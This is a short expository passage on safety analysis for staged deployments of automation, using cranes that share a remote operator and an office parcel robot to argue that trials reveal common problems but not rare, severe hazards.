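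The early stages of a deployment can create their own hazards. If two cranes share an operator while the other two keep their own, ground workers have to remember which cranes respond quickly to a wave. That confusion would not exist in the old yard or the finished one. The UK Civil Aviation Authority addresses such hazards by requiring a separate assessment of each transitional stage, including its risks and safety criteria, so staged deployment requires more analysis.

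A trial is therefore a good substitute for guesses about how often a known problem occurs and how often people recover from it, but not for looking for rare, severe hazards in advance. How much analysis should come before the trial depends on the worst thing that could happen on the first day. For a slow robot that carries parcels around an office, an afternoon with the people who work there might be enough. The people who run the crane yard need to know before the first shared shift that a crane will stop for a person when the operator is looking at another screen.
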